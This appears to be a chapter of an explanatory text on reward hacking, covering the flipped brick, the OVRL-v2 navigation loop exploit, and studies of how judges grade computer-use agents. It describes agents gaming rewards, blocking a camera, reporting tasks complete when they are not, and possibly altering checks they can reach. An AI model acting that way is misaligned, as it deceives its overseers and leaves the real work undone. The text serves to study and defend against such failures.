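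Tools can help judges make better use of the view they already have. OpenAI's white lines took almost no effort to add, but somebody had to notice the false grasps before anyone knew that depth was the problem. Measurement-tampering detectors and asking the AI what it did are more general tools. Lang and colleagues point out that a judge who could ask the AI would no longer need to see everything, but somebody would have to translate the AI's representation of events into terms the judge understands, which is the unsolved part of ELK.

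Access to the simulator state removes the problem of a partial view. The grasping robot was simulated, so a program could have checked whether its fingers touched the object, or shown the judges whether they did. With a physical robot, a person can walk over and look, but only occasionally. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few such laborious judgements with many that take little effort.

The block robot shows roughly how many inspections are needed. When the reward is based on pictures alone, pushing earns 0.59 and covering the lens earns 0.90. If a person inspects a random share a of the attempts and replaces their rewards with the true result, pushing earns 0.59(1 − a) + 0.60a and covering the lens earns 0.90(1 − a). Pushing therefore earns more only when the person inspects more than 34% of attempts.

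A penalty reduces the number of inspections needed. If the robot loses 3 points when an inspection finds a failure that looked like a success, inspecting one attempt in ten is enough, because pushing the block then earns about 0.585 and covering the lens earns 0.54. The robot must not be able to tell in advance which attempts will be inspected, because it might then push the block only on those attempts.

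## Case reports of rewards read from state that were exploited anyway

Reading the simulator's state would have exposed the hand in front of the camera, but agents have also exploited rewards computed from exact state, such as the height of a brick or the distance to a goal. In software tasks, a check that reads an application's files can still produce the wrong result.

### The upside-down brick

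In 2017 Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the arm was rewarded for the height of the red brick's underside, measured when the arm was not touching the brick. The arm turned the red brick over, which raised the underside and was easier than picking the brick up and placing it on the blue one.

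Suppose both bricks are 3 cm tall. The underside of the red brick is then 3 cm above the table both when the brick sits on the blue one and when it lies upside down on the table. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so training did not favor stacking, the harder of the two.

The height was correct in both cases. The designers mistakenly treated the height of one face as proof that the brick was stacked. Krakovna and colleagues name two conditions the rule left out: the red brick's top face has to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face has to line up with the top of the blue brick. A program could have checked both from the same simulator state.

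Reading the simulator state exactly prevents measurement errors, such as a wrong height for the brick's underside, but it doesn't fix a bad reward rule. Bad reward rules are one of the four faults described at the start, and by the earlier theorem nearly all of them are hackable. In this case a picture would probably have been a better source for the reward, since anyone who saw the brick lying on the table would have known it was not stacked.

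### A bonus for stepping in and out

A more complicated reward failed in a similar way in *OVRL-v2* (Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023). The agent receives a photograph taken somewhere in a simulated building and has to find that place. It can step forward 0.25 m, turn 30° to either side, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 1 m of the goal. The policy acts on camera images, while the reward is computed from the exact distance d to the goal and the angle θ between the agent's heading and the correct one.

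The reward came from a 2022 project by Al-Halah, Ramakrishnan and Grauman. With the settings that Yadav and colleagues used, it is

rₜ = 5S + 5F + (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + I(θₜ₋₁ − θₜ) − 0.01

S is 1 if the agent stops within 1 m of the goal, and F is 1 if it also faces within 25° of the right direction. I is 1 whenever the agent is within 1 m. All three are otherwise 0. The agent therefore earns a little for getting closer and, once it is near, for turning the right way. It earns 10 for stopping correctly and loses 0.01 per step.

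The angle counts only inside the 1 m radius. An agent can walk in facing the wrong way, earn the bonus by turning round, walk out, turn back at no cost and start again. A half-turn takes six steps and is worth π, or about 3.14:

| Move | Steps | Distance term | Angle term | Step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step into the radius, facing the wrong way | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Turn to face the right way | 6 | 0 | +3.14 | −0.06 |
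| Step out again | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Turn back outside the radius | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Whole loop | 14 | 0 | +3.14 | −0.14 |

Each loop earns about 3.00, so four loops earn more than the reward of 10 for stopping correctly, and stopping ends the episode. If we ignore discounting, an agent that loops for all 1,000 steps of an episode collects about 213.

This calculation measures the angle relative to the direction the camera faced when the photograph was taken. The paper's appendix describes it as an angle to the goal's location, but under that definition an agent that can only walk forwards would gain nothing from the loop.

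The distance term cannot be exploited in this way, because an agent that moves away loses exactly the reward it gained by approaching. Yadav and colleagues gave the angle term the same property by replacing I(θₜ₋₁ − θₜ) with φₜ₋₁ − φₜ, where φ equals θ inside the radius and π outside it. An agent that leaves while facing the right way now loses 3.14, so the whole loop has a net reward of −0.14.

A bonus is called potential-based when it equals the change in a quantity that depends only on the current state, so any route that returns to its starting state earns a total bonus of zero. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the behaviour of the boat that circled in a lagoon to the lack of this property, since the boat lost no reward on its way back to the same targets.

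With the old reward, the agent learned the loop after about 300 million training steps. Its observed reward then rose sharply while its success rate fell. Its highest success rate at any evaluation was 76.5%, compared with 82.0% for an agent trained on the corrected reward. Because both figures are peaks, they understate how badly the agent did once it was looping.

For a smaller network, the correction shortened the routes but hardly changed the success rate (60.6% before, 59.9% after). At least two other projects had used the old reward before 2023. Yadav and colleagues suspect that nobody had noticed the flaw because it appears only when training is done at a large enough scale. A reward that has worked several times may therefore fail with a stronger network or a longer run.

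### Legs that slide

A simulator can also get the physics wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case from a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the simulator.

This is weaker evidence than the navigation case, because it comes second-hand from a video and Krakovna and colleagues do not say what the reward was computed from. But the choice between state and images might not have mattered. If the robot was rewarded for moving forwards, both the simulator's record of its position and a camera filming the simulation would have shown it doing so.

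Krakovna and colleagues count this as a badly specified task, because the designer wrongly assumed that simulated bodies move as real ones do. A real robot probably couldn't slide along on hooked legs, so the designer has to repair the simulator or rule out the movement in some other way. In the brick task, the designer has to rewrite the reward instead, because an arm could turn over a real brick as easily as a simulated one.

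### What a list of cases can show

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of agents that satisfied their objective as written without achieving its intended purpose. They merged existing lists and added contributions from other researchers. The well-documented navigation case is enough on its own to refute the claim that agents cannot exploit an exact reward.

Such a list can't show how often exploitation happens, because people don't submit projects where nothing went wrong. For the same reason, it can't show which kind of reward is exploited more often. Suppose 4,000 projects used state-based rewards and 200 used image-based ones, and the list held 40 cases from the first group and 10 from the second. The list would have four times as many state-based cases, even though the rate was 1% for state-based rewards and 5% for image-based ones.

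People also report only what they notice, and an upside-down brick is easier to notice on video than a robot that fools its camera.

### Reading an application's files or judging its screenshots

Studies of software tasks do report how many runs they examined. A computer-use agent reads the screen, clicks and types to carry out tasks in ordinary programs, such as buying something from an online shop or changing a setting. Its environment is a computer, so the trainer can often read the state directly. If the task is to export a slide as an image, for example, a short program can look for the file. The trainer can also show screenshots to a vision-language model and ask whether the agent completed the task. Both methods can grade the same runs, so researchers can compare their mistakes.

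Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 runs by web agents on five sets of tasks and had experts decide which had succeeded. They then compared the experts' verdicts with those of 12 model judges and with the rules that normally grade these tasks. Precision is the share of the runs a grader passed that had really succeeded. The judges in this table saw the final screenshot along with the agent's actions and reasoning:

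| Grader | Precision | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 44.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.5% | 13.9% |

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. The rules passed fewer failures but missed 44% of the real successes. For example, one question asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, and an agent gave the right park in a full sentence. The program read the answer correctly but failed it because the rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park", although the user had not asked for that format.

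Many of these rules compare text instead of checking an application's records, so the 44% does not apply to state checks in general. The share also varied a lot between sets of tasks. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) breaks down the same results and reports that the rules missed 8% of successes on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in workplace software, and 46% on WebArena, which covers shops, forums and other websites.

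Missed successes can also lower some agents' scores more than others'. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o under the rules (29.5% against 25.6%), but the experts rated GPT-4o higher (42.3% against 33.3%).

A stricter judge can be about as precise as the rules. *An Illusion of Progress?* tested one called WebJudge, which selects the most relevant screenshots before judging. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, it had a precision of 81% on WebArena, compared with 79% for the rules, but it missed 42% of the successes. On a harder set of workplace tasks, its precision was 90%, but it missed 83% of the successes.

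### When the agent reports that it has finished

Newer models are better judges. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 of them on 1,019 human-labelled runs covering websites, phones and two desktop systems. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the labels on 89.7% of runs. Based on its error rates, about 86% of the runs it passed were real successes.

On 284 especially hard runs, the judge's accuracy fell to 69.7%, the same as it would have scored by failing every run. About half of the hard runs it passed were failures. The judges averaged 52% accuracy on these runs. Across all the judges, wrongly passed runs outnumbered wrongly failed ones by three to one.

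The judges' verdicts depended heavily on what the agent had written. When the researchers removed the agent's reasoning and the text of its actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Showing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. The most common mistake was to pass an unfinished task, often after the agent had said the task was complete.

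This lets the agent easily tamper with the judge's input. If reports of success raise the reward, training will favour policies that report success whether or not they have done the task. The *OSReward* experiments only graded finished runs, so they don't show how strong this effect would be in training. A state check that ignores the agent's text can't be exploited this way.

A judge can also be built to resist it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, wrote the criteria for success before their model saw the run, searched all the screenshots for evidence on each criterion, and trusted the screenshots over the agent's claims. They report that their judge passed 1–8% of failed web runs, while WebJudge passed at least 22% and an older judge at least 45%. They credit the design for the difference, but their judge also ran on a newer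 model than the other two.

Cost also matters because training needs a verdict on every attempt. The *OSReward* paper estimates that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. A written check costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to write one for every task.

### When the check reads the wrong thing

Having a model write the checks would save that labour. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, compared this approach with a judge that looked at the run's observations. Both used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers scored them against each benchmark's official check:

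| Tasks | Grader | Precision | Failed runs passed | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | Visual judge | 79.3% | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Phone apps | Model-written state check | 77.8% | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| Desktop programs | Visual judge | 68.2% | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| Desktop programs | Model-written state check | 70.6% | 25.9% | 21.9% |
| Scientific software | Visual judge | 42.9% | 24.8% | 40.0% |
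| Scientific software | Model-written state check | 50.9% | 21.7% | 27.5% |

Access to the state reduced the number of missed successes but made little difference to how many failures were counted as successes. A program that checks the wrong file or setting reads it accurately, but the result doesn't show whether the agent did the task. In the flipped-brick case, the reward was likewise an accurate reading of the wrong quantity.

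Precision was lowest on the scientific software largely because successes were rare there. Judging from the figures, only about a quarter of those runs succeeded. Successes are also often rare early in training.

The researchers' own system, which can look at the screen, read files and abstain, did better. It passed 7.7% of the failed runs on the phone tasks and 13.9% on the desktop tasks. But the official checks were the reference in all these comparisons, so if an official check was wrong, a grader that disagreed with it would have been marked wrong instead.

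*Back to Basics* (2026) includes a human audit of web-task runs on which a model judge and the task's own check disagreed. In 34 of the 36 audited runs that the judge had passed and the check had failed, the person agreed with the judge. The researchers later corrected more of the checks. An agent can also alter a state check that runs somewhere the agent can access.

A judge that sees only screenshots can miss successes as well as failures. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 321 desktop runs. In all but 40 of them, the decisive evidence was in a file or setting that the screen did not reliably show. In one run, the agent updated a spreadsheet from the command line but the window did not refresh, so a judge that saw only the screen marked the run as a failure.

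The most accurate of four existing visual judges passed only 9 of 150 failed runs but rejected 59 of 171 successful ones. The judges in *OSReward* were instead too lenient, possibly because they had the agent's written account of the run, whereas the judges here relied mainly on images.

Shi and colleagues also trained agents on two kinds of reward. The agent succeeded on 34.9% of tasks when the reward came from the benchmark's own scripts, and on 34.0% when it came from a model that inspected files, settings and the screen. They did not train an agent on a screenshot judge, so the experiment does not show how much worse that would have been. The benchmark grades success with scripts of the same kind as those used for the reward, so an agent that had learned to exploit a flaw in them would have scored well.
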